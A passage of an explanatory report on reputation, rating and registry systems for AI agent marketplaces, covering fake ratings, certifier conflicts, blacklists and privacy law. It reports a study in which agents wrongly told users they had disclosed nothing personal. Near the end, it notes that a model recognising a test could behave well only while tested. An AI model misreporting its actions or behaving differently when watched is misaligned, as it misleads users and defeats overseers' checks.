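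A cheat may also keep its name, which leaves it with a lower score but still a long record. In numerical solutions of the model, cheating was generally worthwhile in more situations when agents could keep their names than when they had to start afresh. Bad ratings can do no more than force a cheat to start afresh, because an agent whose standing falls below a newcomer's will start again under a new name.

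Human sellers seem to stop protecting their reputations before they quit. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed a panel of eBay sellers. When a seller got its first negative rating, its weekly sales growth fell from 5% to -8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

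An earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's paper suggests that a seller makes less effort after its first negative rating because it has less reputation to protect. Sellers who leave may also come back under a new identity. But a seller who falls ill or runs short of money might also ship late, receive complaints and close the account without having planned to cheat anyone.

### Faking a good record

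In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur named the practice of one party secretly running many identities a "Sybil attack". He argued that an open network can't realistically prevent it unless a central authority verifies identities. Most simply, a seller can use spare accounts to give its main one high ratings. It can also use them to complain about rivals. A seller without spare accounts can pay strangers for reviews or agree with another trader to swap top ratings. Writing fake reviews by hand takes work, and careless writers repeat themselves, but a language model can write a thousand different reviews for very little money.

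Ratings can also become inflated without fake accounts. On early eBay, buyers and sellers rated each other, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. Friedman and Resnick tell of a buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than the purchase price and a request not to leave a negative comment. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Delegates could revive the problem, because a buyer's delegate could offer a good rating in exchange for a discount, at no expense to its principal.

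Inflated ratings can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of buyers' learning to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time, even though the ratings were biased. Buyers can allow for a bias that affects all sellers, for example by treating 95% positive as a warning when 99% is normal. They can't allow for fake ratings in the same way, because each cheating seller decides how many to add.

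### What the ratings in live registries contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and rating made under the Ethereum standard ERC-8004 on three blockchains, from the launch in early 2026 to May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
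| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers as likely Sybils if the same account had first sent them money. A common source isn't proof, because a company might fund accounts for many real users. But the largest groups also posted the same scores with the same labels for long lists of agents, which looks much more like the behavior of software than of customers. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there usually take.

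The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from a newly funded account. One top rating would lift the median agent's average above 90. Lowering a score is just as easy, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had an average of 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, and a single rating of about −155,000 would cut that to zero.

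Fake ratings pushed scores in both directions. Among agents that also had ratings from unflagged reviewers, ratings from flagged reviewers raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Hardly anyone seems to be correcting false ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains no withdrawn ratings, and the registry for independent checks was barely used.

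It is less clear that anyone has lost money this way. The median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in payments, and the study did not examine whether buyers relied on the scores. ERC-8004's designers also expected other services to filter the raw ratings, though few of those services exist yet. The figures are good evidence that faking is cheap and common, but they are little help in judging how well a reputation system would work with genuine ratings. The registries have kept growing, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026.

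### Making new names scarce or expensive

Identity checks address both resets and Sybils. Friedman and Resnick propose a version that keeps people anonymous. An intermediary that knows who everyone is certifies one name per person in each market, using a cryptographic method that hides the name from the intermediary. Friedman and Resnick compare this to sealing a letter in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. Traders then cooperate only with certified names, so honest newcomers can show that they aren't returning cheats and don't have to accept worse treatment at first.

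The scheme works if the intermediary can tell people apart. In a market of delegates, it has to tell principals apart. Many of these are companies, and a cheat can set up another company or pay somebody to lend a name. A firm may also have good reasons to run 50 delegates. If they all share one name, a mistake by one damages the reputation of the other 49.

Reputation abuse is easier to prevent when an operator controls who joins. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested a system in which a coordinator assigns tasks, has every output checked and gives less work to agents with poor reputations. The system contained 99.3% of the output from malicious agents, including some that misbehaved only intermittently. But this approach suits a company's own pool of agents better than an open market, where no coordinator sees everything being sold.

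An entry fee can deter cheating without identifying anyone, as long as it exceeds what a cheat can gain before bad ratings take effect. But one fee has to suit everybody. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a given sum of money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. Cheating once gains a player 1 unit, so a fee that deters the rich costs the poor 100 units. The poor expect to earn only 10 units in all their time in the market, so they stay out. Deals of different sizes cause the same problem. A fee high enough to deter a dishonest car dealer would keep out anybody who wants to sell a bicycle.

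A stake is fairer to honest agents in this respect because they get it back, although it ties up their capital and someone has to decide when it is forfeited. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* also suggests stakes for reviewers, who would forfeit them if someone successfully disputed their ratings. This would make fake praise riskier, but it would also make honest complaints riskier.

### Making ratings harder to fake

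Marketplaces could accept ratings only from paying customers and give more weight to larger payments. The weighting matters because a seller can buy from itself. Suppose a marketplace charges 5% commission and a seller wants a record of 2,000 good sales, like that of the postcard dealer on eBay. The seller could buy 2,000 of its own items at $1 each and would lose only the $100 commission. If buyers then pay $6 more for each of its bicycles, the seller recovers that after 17 sales. If the marketplace weights ratings by payment, a record equivalent to 2,000 bicycle sales at $75 each would take $150,000 of fake purchases. The commission would be $7,500, which the seller would need 1,250 sales to recover.

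Weighting ratings by transaction value does much less to deter fake ratings when there is no commission. On a blockchain, a seller can pay itself directly and lose little more than the network fee, though it needs enough money to send back and forth. Weighting by value also gives a person cheated on one bicycle little influence on the score of a seller with large clients.

The same study recommends replacing the average rating with the median, so that one absurd number can't change a score, and limiting the influence of reviewers funded from the same source. A median protects an agent only while most ratings are honest. On Base, 92.6% of the scored ratings came from flagged reviewers, so a median would mostly reflect the fakes. Limiting the influence of reviewers who share funding would help more, until cheats learned to fund their accounts from different sources.

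Another approach is to weight each rating by how much the rater is trusted. The best-known method is EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks. It starts with a few participants that everyone has agreed to trust. Each participant divides its trust among those it has had good dealings with, in proportion to how good those dealings were, and the calculation repeats until the trust scores settle. At every step, a fixed share of all trust returns to the starting group.

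A thousand Sybils that praise only one another gain no trust, because none flows into their circle from outside. If some gets in, the circle can keep it for a while by passing it around. Suppose honest participants pass 0.2% of all trust into the circle at each step, and 15% of trust returns to the starting group. The circle ends up with 0.2% × 0.85/0.15, or about 1.1% of all trust, however many identities it contains. To gain more, the cheat has to win over more honest participants.

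Zhang and colleagues apply a similar idea to payments. In AgentValve, each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it has dealt with. A buyer can pay a seller only if a chain of these links between them has enough unused trust to cover the price. The payment reserves the price on each link in the chain. A good or neutral report frees the reserved trust, and a bad report uses it up permanently. If honest agents have extended $20 of trust in total to a cheat and its Sybils, honest buyers can lose at most $20 to them, even if the Sybils extend each other $1,000. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit, and approving an ordinary payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

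The limit stops a good score from unlocking unlimited sums, but a cheat can still earn trust honestly and then take all of it. Buyers can also file false bad reports to use up the trust between honest agents. An attacker must first pay honest sellers to get into the network. If chains can have at most four links, each dollar it spends this way can destroy up to $3 of trust.

Both systems depend on their starting group. If a cheat gets into it, or honest sellers have no links to it, the results will be wrong even if the calculations are correct. In AgentValve, new sellers pay a member of the starting group for their first link, so newcomers are again paying dues.

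None of this stops an agent from earning a good reputation in one kind of work and using it in another. Cabral and Hortacsu noted that eBay sellers could build up favourable ratings by making cheap purchases. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each kind of work and giving more weight to thoroughly checked results. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 expert-reviewed security audits. For an audit of software that handles $10 million, the system ignores the debugging records and prefers the second agent. The first may have to put up a larger stake or may be turned away.

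Separate records for each line of work take longer to fill. If buyers need about 25 deals to judge a seller, an agent in four lines of work needs about 100. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that cheats may also collude with the people who check the work. They suggest assigning checkers at random and getting a second opinion on important jobs, but haven't yet tested any part of the design.

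## Conflicts of interest in rating bodies and agent registries

Many defences against fake reputations rely on a party that certifies names, inspects work or decides which reviewers to trust. A cheat who can't fool that party may be able to bribe it. The party may also earn money from the agents it judges, or sell agents of its own.

### Why traders might want a single judge

In the 12th and 13th centuries, merchants from across Europe traded at the Champagne fairs in France, and a cheat could be far away before the victim noticed. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how private judges might have kept such merchants honest without a state to enforce their rulings. Merchants in the model never meet the same partner twice and can't see how others have behaved. They need to consult only one person:

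1. Before a deal, each merchant can pay the judge a small fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, and either can cheat.
3. A cheated merchant can pay to bring a complaint, but only after having consulted the judge in step 1.
4. The judge orders the cheat to pay damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but the judge records the unpaid judgment, and later partners refuse to deal honestly with that merchant.

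The damages must at least equal the larger of the cheat's gain and the victim's cost of complaining, but if they are too high, the cheat will leave the market instead of paying. In the bicycle example, an honest deal earns each side $20 and cheating adds $10. Suppose consulting the judge costs $1, complaining costs $12, and the next deal is worth 90% as much to a merchant as this one. Any award between $12 and $171 then keeps everyone honest. If merchants trade so rarely that the next deal is worth less than about 39% as much as this one, no award works.

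The restriction in step 3 gives merchants a reason to check. In the model, a merchant who skips the check can't complain, and the partner, knowing this, will cheat. Without the restriction, few merchants would pay to check, because checking mostly protects other people by making it harder for cheats to find partners.

Splitting the record among several judges would weaken it. Milgrom and colleagues point out that a merchant could visit a smaller fair, make one dishonest sale and return to Champagne in good standing.

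The real fairs may not have worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions enforced contracts there. If they are right, the fairs are not evidence that private record-keepers can work without courts. The model still describes the incentives such a record-keeper would have to get right.

### When the judge wants a bribe

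A judge could try to extort money from an honest merchant by threatening to report a false judgment. Milgrom and colleagues show that this threat can fail if merchants expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand at every later deal. An honest merchant will then refuse to pay and skip the current deal, so the judge will lose a fee and gain nothing.

But a merchant could pay the bribe, cheat on the current deal and quit. With the bicycle's payoffs, merchants resist doing this only if the next deal is worth at least 60% as much as the current one, compared with 39% when the judge is honest. A market of short-lived delegates could therefore be vulnerable to extortion even if an honest judge could keep it free of cheating.

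Bribes from guilty merchants are harder to prevent than extortion, and the three economists leave the problem unsolved. A seller who hides an unpaid judgment can make up to $29 by cheating the next buyer and can share that money with the judge. A victim of extortion knows about it and can stop using the judge, but a buyer who relies on an altered record doesn't know it was altered.

### What happened when borrowers paid for ratings

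Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Borrowers pay for the ratings and investors use them for free, so an agency has to please borrowers without losing investors' trust.

Credit ratings became less informative in industries where competition among agencies grew, although many regulators had hoped competition would improve them. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where its share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became a poorer guide to bond yields and defaults. In one version of the analysis, firms that S&P rated as risky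 were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe when Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency guards its reputation to protect future profits, and that a new competitor reduces those profits. Bond defaults are also rare and may come years after a rating, so investors are slow to notice when an agency becomes lax.

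Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the result. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they found no link between Fitch's market share and ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. But a study of international firms, described by HKUST (2023), found that global agencies inflated their ratings more after losing market power. The evidence leans towards competition making ratings worse when borrowers pay for them, and none of the three studies found that it made them better.

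Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model one way competition between rating agencies can do harm. An agency typically earns its fee only if the borrower publishes the rating, so a borrower can see a proposed rating, reject it and try another agency, a practice called ratings shopping. In the model, some investors see through this while others take published ratings at face value. Over a broad range of assumptions, two agencies serve the market worse than one, even though two ratings could give investors more information.

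Shopping among raters inflates ratings even if every rater is honest. Suppose each rater mistakenly approves 20% of dishonest sellers, and the raters make their mistakes independently. A dishonest seller then has a 20% chance of approval if it can try one rater, 36% if it can try two, and 67% if it can try five. Buyers see only the approval, not the rejections. A delegate that checks only for a badge is in the same position as the trusting investor.

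Bolton and colleagues also find that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings for customers who bring them a lot of business. A provider with thousands of delegates to certify might therefore have an influence over a certifier that someone selling one bicycle does not.

### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits. The factories hired and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed four things:

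- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, less than it would usually cost to take all the readings.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees an audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

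Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that emissions were within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. *Phys.org*'s *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the law on particulates, while standard audits led to citations for 7%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

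The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, and Duflo and colleagues think they depend on one another. Repeat visits do little if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors with a reputation for leniency keep getting work. Random assignment doesn't help much either if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the readings. If the fee is higher but nobody checks the audits, plants can still pay auditors on the side. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price.

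### Who profits from agent registries

Ethereum's ERC-8004 has the same basic flaw as credit ratings, because an agent's owner picks the validator that checks it. Validators' posted scores are public, but an owner can first ask for private trials and then request an official check only from a validator that would pass the agent.

Other operators have different conflicts. The Agent Name Service, which verifies who runs an agent, originated at GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names. According to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, owners register agents through GoDaddy's own interface. The process is automatic for domains GoDaddy manages, but owners of other domains have to set up some records by hand. The documentation lists no fee, but GoDaddy also sells hosting, email and commerce services. A slide in *ANS* (Bladel, 2026), a GoDaddy presentation to the domain industry, compares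 an estimate of more than a billion AI agents by 2030 with about 350 million registered domain names.

GoDaddy's advocacy deserves some skepticism for that reason. Sine, its chief strategy and legal officer, warns that without a shared standard the agent economy will grow inside private silos, where one company's agents work best with its preferred merchants. The worry is reasonable, but the proposed solution would also create demand for GoDaddy's products. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points out that the rival DNSid scheme comes from another domain company, Identity Digital.

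The Linux Foundation took over the Agent Name Service project in November 2026, with a steering committee and eleven named backers. This gives other companies a say in the standard, but some backers have their own interests. Salesforce, for example, sells AI agents.

The table compares the incentives of several gatekeepers. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five registry designs, including Entra Agent ID, a Microsoft directory for businesses.

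| Gatekeeper | Source of income | Who can shut an agent out | Interest in agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy's registry | Domain names, hosting and other services | GoDaddy, by revoking a certificate | Sells services to agents' owners |
| Visa and Mastercard | Fees on payments | The network, by refusing approval | Earn more when approved agents spend more |
| Amazon's store | Sales, sellers' fees and advertising | Amazon, by blocking the agent | Has its own AI shopping tools |
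| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Business subscriptions | The customer's administrators | Microsoft sells agents |
| ERC-8004 validators | Not set by the standard | Nobody | The agent's owner picks the validator |

The card networks have a reason to exclude agents that cause disputes, but little reason to exclude agents that bluff to get a better price and pay reliably. Amazon's conflict is more direct because it competes with some of the agents it blocks.

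A registry can also favour an agent through the order of its listings, without falsifying the agent's record. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how AI agents choose tools from a list. Changing the order of identical listings moved the agents' picks by about 72 percentage points. A registry operator that sells agents could list its own first, or sell the top position.

A registry's admission rules affect how much influence its operator can sell. *AgentHub* (2025) contrasts the software registries npm and PyPI, which accept most submissions after light checks, with CRAN and Apple's App Store, which review submissions by hand. Light checks let in more cheats, but strict manual review gives applicants more reason to bribe reviewers.

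As a safeguard against tampering, GoDaddy promises that its registry will keep a permanent public log of every registration, renewal and revocation, so outsiders could see if an agent's certificate had disappeared. The log would not show whether the reason for revoking it was fair.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

Bolton and colleagues suggest that rating agencies should collect their fees before proposing a rating and be required to publish every rating a borrower requests. The first rule removes the financial reward for a flattering rating, and the second prevents borrowers from hiding a bad one. But a seller could still choose a certifier known for leniency, and a certifier that has already been paid has less reason to work carefully.

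Random assignment takes that choice away from the seller, provided the seller can't go elsewhere. Gujarat's regulator could impose it on factories, but an agent's owner can move to a registry that doesn't use it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry independent of every company that makes or uses agents. Regulators could require registration for regulated business, and each company's software would then refuse contact with unregistered agents. This would make random assignment enforceable, but it would also give one registry enormous power, since an agent it wrongly removed could not deal with any company covered by the rule.

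If buyers paid for ratings, as merchants do in the law merchant model, raters would have less reason to overrate sellers. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Each buyer gains little from a check. If 5% of sellers hide a fault that costs the buyer $30, a perfect check is worth $1.50, and a buyer who can copy someone else's result will pay nothing. A marketplace could adopt the law merchant model's rule that only buyers who paid for a check can file a claim. Even then, as *How to Count AIs* observes, some parties prefer not to look closely at whom they deal with, because checks cause delays and may lose them business.

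Publishing the raw data would let several scorers compete and let anyone recalculate a suspicious score. Whether this helps depends on who picks the scorer. A seller with ten scores will display the best one, which is ratings shopping again, but a buyer's delegate can take the median or use the scorer that has predicted complaints most accurately. Bad data would still limit every scorer, and as Zhang and colleagues note, few of the ratings on ERC-8004 come with evidence of a real transaction.

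Liability would make raters pay for their mistakes. Suppose a certifier charges sellers $1 a sale and owes the buyer $30 whenever a certified seller hides a fault. Even without other costs, it loses money if sellers hide faults in more than one in thirty certified sales. It has a strong reason to check carefully, but also a reason to turn away sellers it knows little about, including honest newcomers. It is also difficult to prove that a rater is to blame, because a corrupt rating can look like an honest mistake. American credit rating agencies have long defended their ratings in court as opinions protected by free speech rights.

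### Why agents are easier to test than bonds

Credit raters can get away with poor work for years because nobody can test a bond repeatedly to check its rating. An AI delegate's certificate is easier to check, because one tester can run the delegate through a thousand simulated bicycle sales overnight and another can repeat the test the next morning. Suppose someone rechecks one certificate in five, and a false one that is caught costs the certifier $5,000 in future work. The certifier's expected loss from a false certificate is then $1,000, so it would want a bribe of more than that. A seller who saves $10 per sale by hiding a faulty latch would need over a hundred dishonest sales to recover the bribe.

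In this respect, delegates are more like Gujarat's factories, whose emissions a second auditor could remeasure. But the factories knew in advance when auditors would come, so they could run their pollution controls that day and turn them off afterwards. Similarly, a model that recognises a test could behave well only while it is being tested.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that evaluating a model requires access to its training data and procedures as well as its outputs, and that government and academic labs can't replicate the largest commercial models. Providers of delegates control that access, and if they can choose which testers receive it, they can favour lenient ones. Randomly assigning testers would therefore work only if providers had to admit whichever tester was drawn.

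## Blacklists, due process and privacy

A registry that takes no bribes can still list the wrong agent, and the harm usually falls on a person. A seller whose delegate is put on a shared blacklist by mistake may lose most of their buyers. Even an accurate record reduces privacy, because it also describes the life of the person the agent works for.

### What a record of an agent's dealings reveals

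Customers who pool what they bought and what they paid can expose a small overcharge that star ratings would miss, but they also reveal much more about themselves.

Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a set price and allows for a job interview that the traveller's employer doesn't know about. No single company needs all of this information, but companies that see the same identifier could combine what each of them knows. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) points out that an observer can also infer someone's wealth from their purchases, job history and retirement contributions.

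Agents that use websites also reveal information about their users through their choices. In *AgentTell* (2026), an agent that opened the guide to a particular subscription plan revealed which plan its user had, and one that registered through a particular congregation's page revealed the user's religion. The agents were often careful, typing the information in manually in 88% of sessions where they could have revealed the user's health provider. But they often told users, wrongly, that they had disclosed nothing personal.

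A conversation can also reveal how much a buyer is willing to pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a Claude model shop for headphones on behalf of consumers such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile. The researchers assigned each consumer a maximum price, from $50 to $500, but did not tell the buyer's agent. Another copy of the model read the 360 conversations and estimated those maximums. Its estimates rose by an average of $1.00 for each extra dollar in the true maximum, but were still off by $48 on average. When the agent had a secret budget and no description of the consumer, the estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar.

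Deleting every clue to the consumer's identity from the transcripts barely helped, because the agent's questions were revealing enough. One model played every role, and it may be unusually good at interpreting its own behavior. Still, a principal may get a better price by giving the delegate a price limit instead of personal details, though the delegate will have less information about what to look for.

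Payments also leak information. In *Hardening x402*, Stantchev (2026) explains that each payment request under Coinbase's x402 protocol contains a web address, a description and a reason, all in plain text. The seller's server and the company that settles the payment both receive them, typically without any agreement on how they may use the data. An agent that pays a fraction of a cent for each medical article therefore reveals which articles it bought. Stantchev built a filter that removes personal details before a request is sent, but it missed about one detail in six in a test on 2,000 synthetic requests.

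*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that someone who can only watch network traffic may learn which agents a person uses and, over time, infer sensitive facts about that person.

### How people get on and off existing lists

Banks and card companies have kept exclusion lists for decades. ChexSystems collects reports of mishandled bank accounts, and many American banks check them before opening a new account. MATCH is Mastercard's list of merchants whose banks have stopped processing their card payments.

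| List | Grounds for an entry | How long it lasts | Ways to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChexSystems | Bounced cheques, unpaid fees, suspected fraud | Five years | Dispute it as wrong or out of date |
| Credit file | Late payments, debts in collection, bankruptcy | Usually up to seven years | Dispute it as wrong or out of date |
| MATCH | Excessive fraud or chargebacks, illegal sales, insolvency and other listed reasons | Five years | The bank reports an error, or the merchant fixes a data-security failure |

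Credit Karma's *How long does my information stay in ChexSystems?* says that US law would let ChexSystems keep some entries for seven years. The personal-finance site WalletHub reports that banks have no standard definition of "fraud" or "account abuse". A report of suspected fraud does not show whether the customer was the culprit or the victim.

Mastercard sets the rules for MATCH in its *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025). When a bank drops a merchant and has reason to believe that one of the listed grounds applies, it must add the merchant to the list within five days. One ground is chargebacks (payments reversed after a complaint) that exceed 1.5% of the merchant's sales transactions and total at least $5,000. A shop that sells $75 bicycles would need at least 67 chargebacks to meet that threshold, so a small-scale cheat could stay off the list.

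MATCH is good at catching merchants who come back under a new name. It stores details of up to five owners and searches by name, address, phone number and, in the United States, Social Security number. It also matches similar names, such as "Rogers" and "Rokers", so it may confuse two people. A victim of identity theft may be on the list without knowing it, so Mastercard tells banks to take extra care with such entries.

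A merchant who wants to get off the list must ask the bank that added it. The bank must answer within 30 days, but no independent body reviews its answer. In its privacy notice for MATCH, Mastercard (2025) says it redirects requests from individuals to the relevant bank where appropriate. That bank has already dropped the merchant and has little to gain from reopening the case. Mastercard forbids banks to use the list to collect minor debts. The trade magazine The Green Sheet describes a bank that listed a controversial merchant for fraud when there had been none. The bank later withdrew the entry and acknowledged that it had dropped the merchant only to protect its own reputation.

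Banks may still accept a merchant that appears on MATCH, so the list is formally only a warning. Buyers' AI delegates could turn such a warning into a ban if they all followed a rule to refuse listed sellers, and nobody would then consider whether a listing was fair.

### Which laws could reach an agent's score

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) protects people with bad bank or credit reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, explains these rights in *How do I dispute an error on my checking account consumer report?* A bank that rejects someone because of a report must say which company supplied it, and the person can then get a free copy. If the person disputes an entry, the company must investigate and correct any errors. A person who loses the dispute can add a short statement to the file. The card company Firstcard says investigations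 usually have a 30-day deadline and that entries nobody can verify must be removed.

The Act also covers reports on a person's "general reputation" if a company compiles them for others to use in decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and certain other dealings. A registry that scored people's delegates and sold the scores to lenders could therefore be covered, but a marketplace that acts only on its own experience with a seller probably would not be. No court seems to have ruled on a score for an AI agent. In 2024 the regulator advised that the Act covers algorithmic scores of workers that employers buy, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025.

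European law goes further in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the data behind her score, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

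The court held that producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in people's protection, since the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated. A registry would be in much the same position as SCHUFA if buyers' delegates applied its scores automatically. It would need explicit consent, a law that authorises the scoring, or a contract for which the scoring is necessary. If it relied on consent or a contract, it would also have to offer human review and a chance to contest the score. The rules are stricter for scores based on data about religion or health, which an agent's purchases can easily reveal.

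Losing one $75 bicycle sale is probably not a significant effect, but losing access to the marketplace where someone earns a living probably is. The threshold may be fairly low. In February 2025 the same court ruled that a customer who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the automated credit check had used their data.

Both laws protect human beings, so it matters whose conduct a score describes.

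| Score describes | FCRA | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| A person's shopping delegate | Possibly, if an outside company compiles it for a covered purpose | Yes, if it largely decides something significant |
| A sole trader's delegate | Doubtful for business dealings | Yes, on the same condition |
| A company's delegate | No | No, unless it also rates an individual |
| A model with thousands of users | Probably not | Unclear until someone applies it to a particular person |

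The largest gap is in the last row. A shop that refuses all delegates running on a certain model may turn away a customer with an excellent record, who may have no file to correct. Article 22 arguably still applies, because SCHUFA also scored people by the conduct of others with similar characteristics.

The European rules may change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would make it easier to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract, even where a human could have made it. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonyms (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). An agent's identifier would therefore still count as personal data when it can be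 traced to a person. The member states will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

### How long a mark should last

Suppose a marketplace bans 100 sellers, each of whom would otherwise make 50 sales a year. An honest seller earns $20 a sale, so a wrongful ban costs that seller $1,000 a year. A cheat who returns hides a fault in every sale, costing buyers $30 a sale, or $1,500 a year. The table compares the combined losses of wrongly banned sellers and cheated buyers over five years.

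| The 100 banned sellers | One-year ban | Five-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cheats, 75 honest | $225,000 | $375,000 |
| 84 cheats, 16 honest | $520,000 | $80,000 |
| 25 cheats, 75 honest; appeals free 5 cheats and 45 honest sellers | $187,500 | $187,500 |

In the first row, the one-year ban costs honest sellers $75,000, and the 25 cheats then take $150,000 from buyers over the other four years. The shorter ban does less total harm in this case, but much more when most of the banned sellers are guilty. The two bans do equal harm when 40% are guilty. A statistical test can flag mostly innocent agents, so a flag alone justifies only a short ban, while a proven lie can justify a longer one.

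Appeals reduce the losses under both bans in the first row, even though they lift the ban on some cheats. They also remove the difference between the two bans, because 40% of the sellers who remain banned are cheats. Hearing 100 appeals at $100 each would cost $10,000 and still be worthwhile.

The comparison assumes that cheats never reform. If half of the 84 cheats in the second row became honest after a year, losses under the one-year ban would fall to $268,000. The longer ban would cost $248,000, because it would also keep 42 reformed sellers out of work. Forgetting old offences is therefore more reasonable when offenders reform, and principals can change their delegates' instructions at any time.

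A longer ban is also a stronger deterrent. Hiding faults earns a seller an extra $500 a year. To deter sellers from doing this, a one-year ban has to be at least 50 percentage points more likely for cheats than for honest sellers, while a five-year ban needs a gap of only 10 points. Neither ban deters a cheat who can easily return under a new identity.

Courts sometimes decide how long records can be kept. On the day of the OQ ruling, the EU court also ruled on SCHUFA's records of people whom a court had released from their remaining debts. Germany's public register shows these releases for six months, but SCHUFA had been keeping them for three years. The EU court held that SCHUFA could not keep them longer than the register did. SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies* explains that even within the six months, a person can ask for erasure, and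 SCHUFA must comply unless it has overriding legitimate grounds.

### The case for full records

Defenders of full records point out that privacy for sellers costs buyers money. In the table's second row, the shorter ban saves honest sellers $64,000 and costs buyers $504,000. Those buyers did nothing wrong, and each lost money to someone the marketplace already knew had cheated. A wrongly banned seller can at least appeal, but a buyer can't avoid a cheat whose record is gone. Deleting a complaint also removes the victim's account of what happened.

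Deleting old marks can also hurt honest sellers. If marks disappear after a year, a seller with a clean record looks the same as one whose mark has just expired, and cautious buyers will trust both less. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) predicts that lasting, verified identities will reduce how much sellers' agents extract from buyers when future business is valuable, and that this effect will be weaker if new identities are easy to get. The predictions come from a theoretical model, but they agree with the older work on free pseudonyms.

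This argument is strongest for proven misconduct by sellers who deal with the public. It is weaker for shoppers, whose records reveal more about their private lives and who have fewer opportunities to harm anyone.

### Sharing less without hiding misconduct

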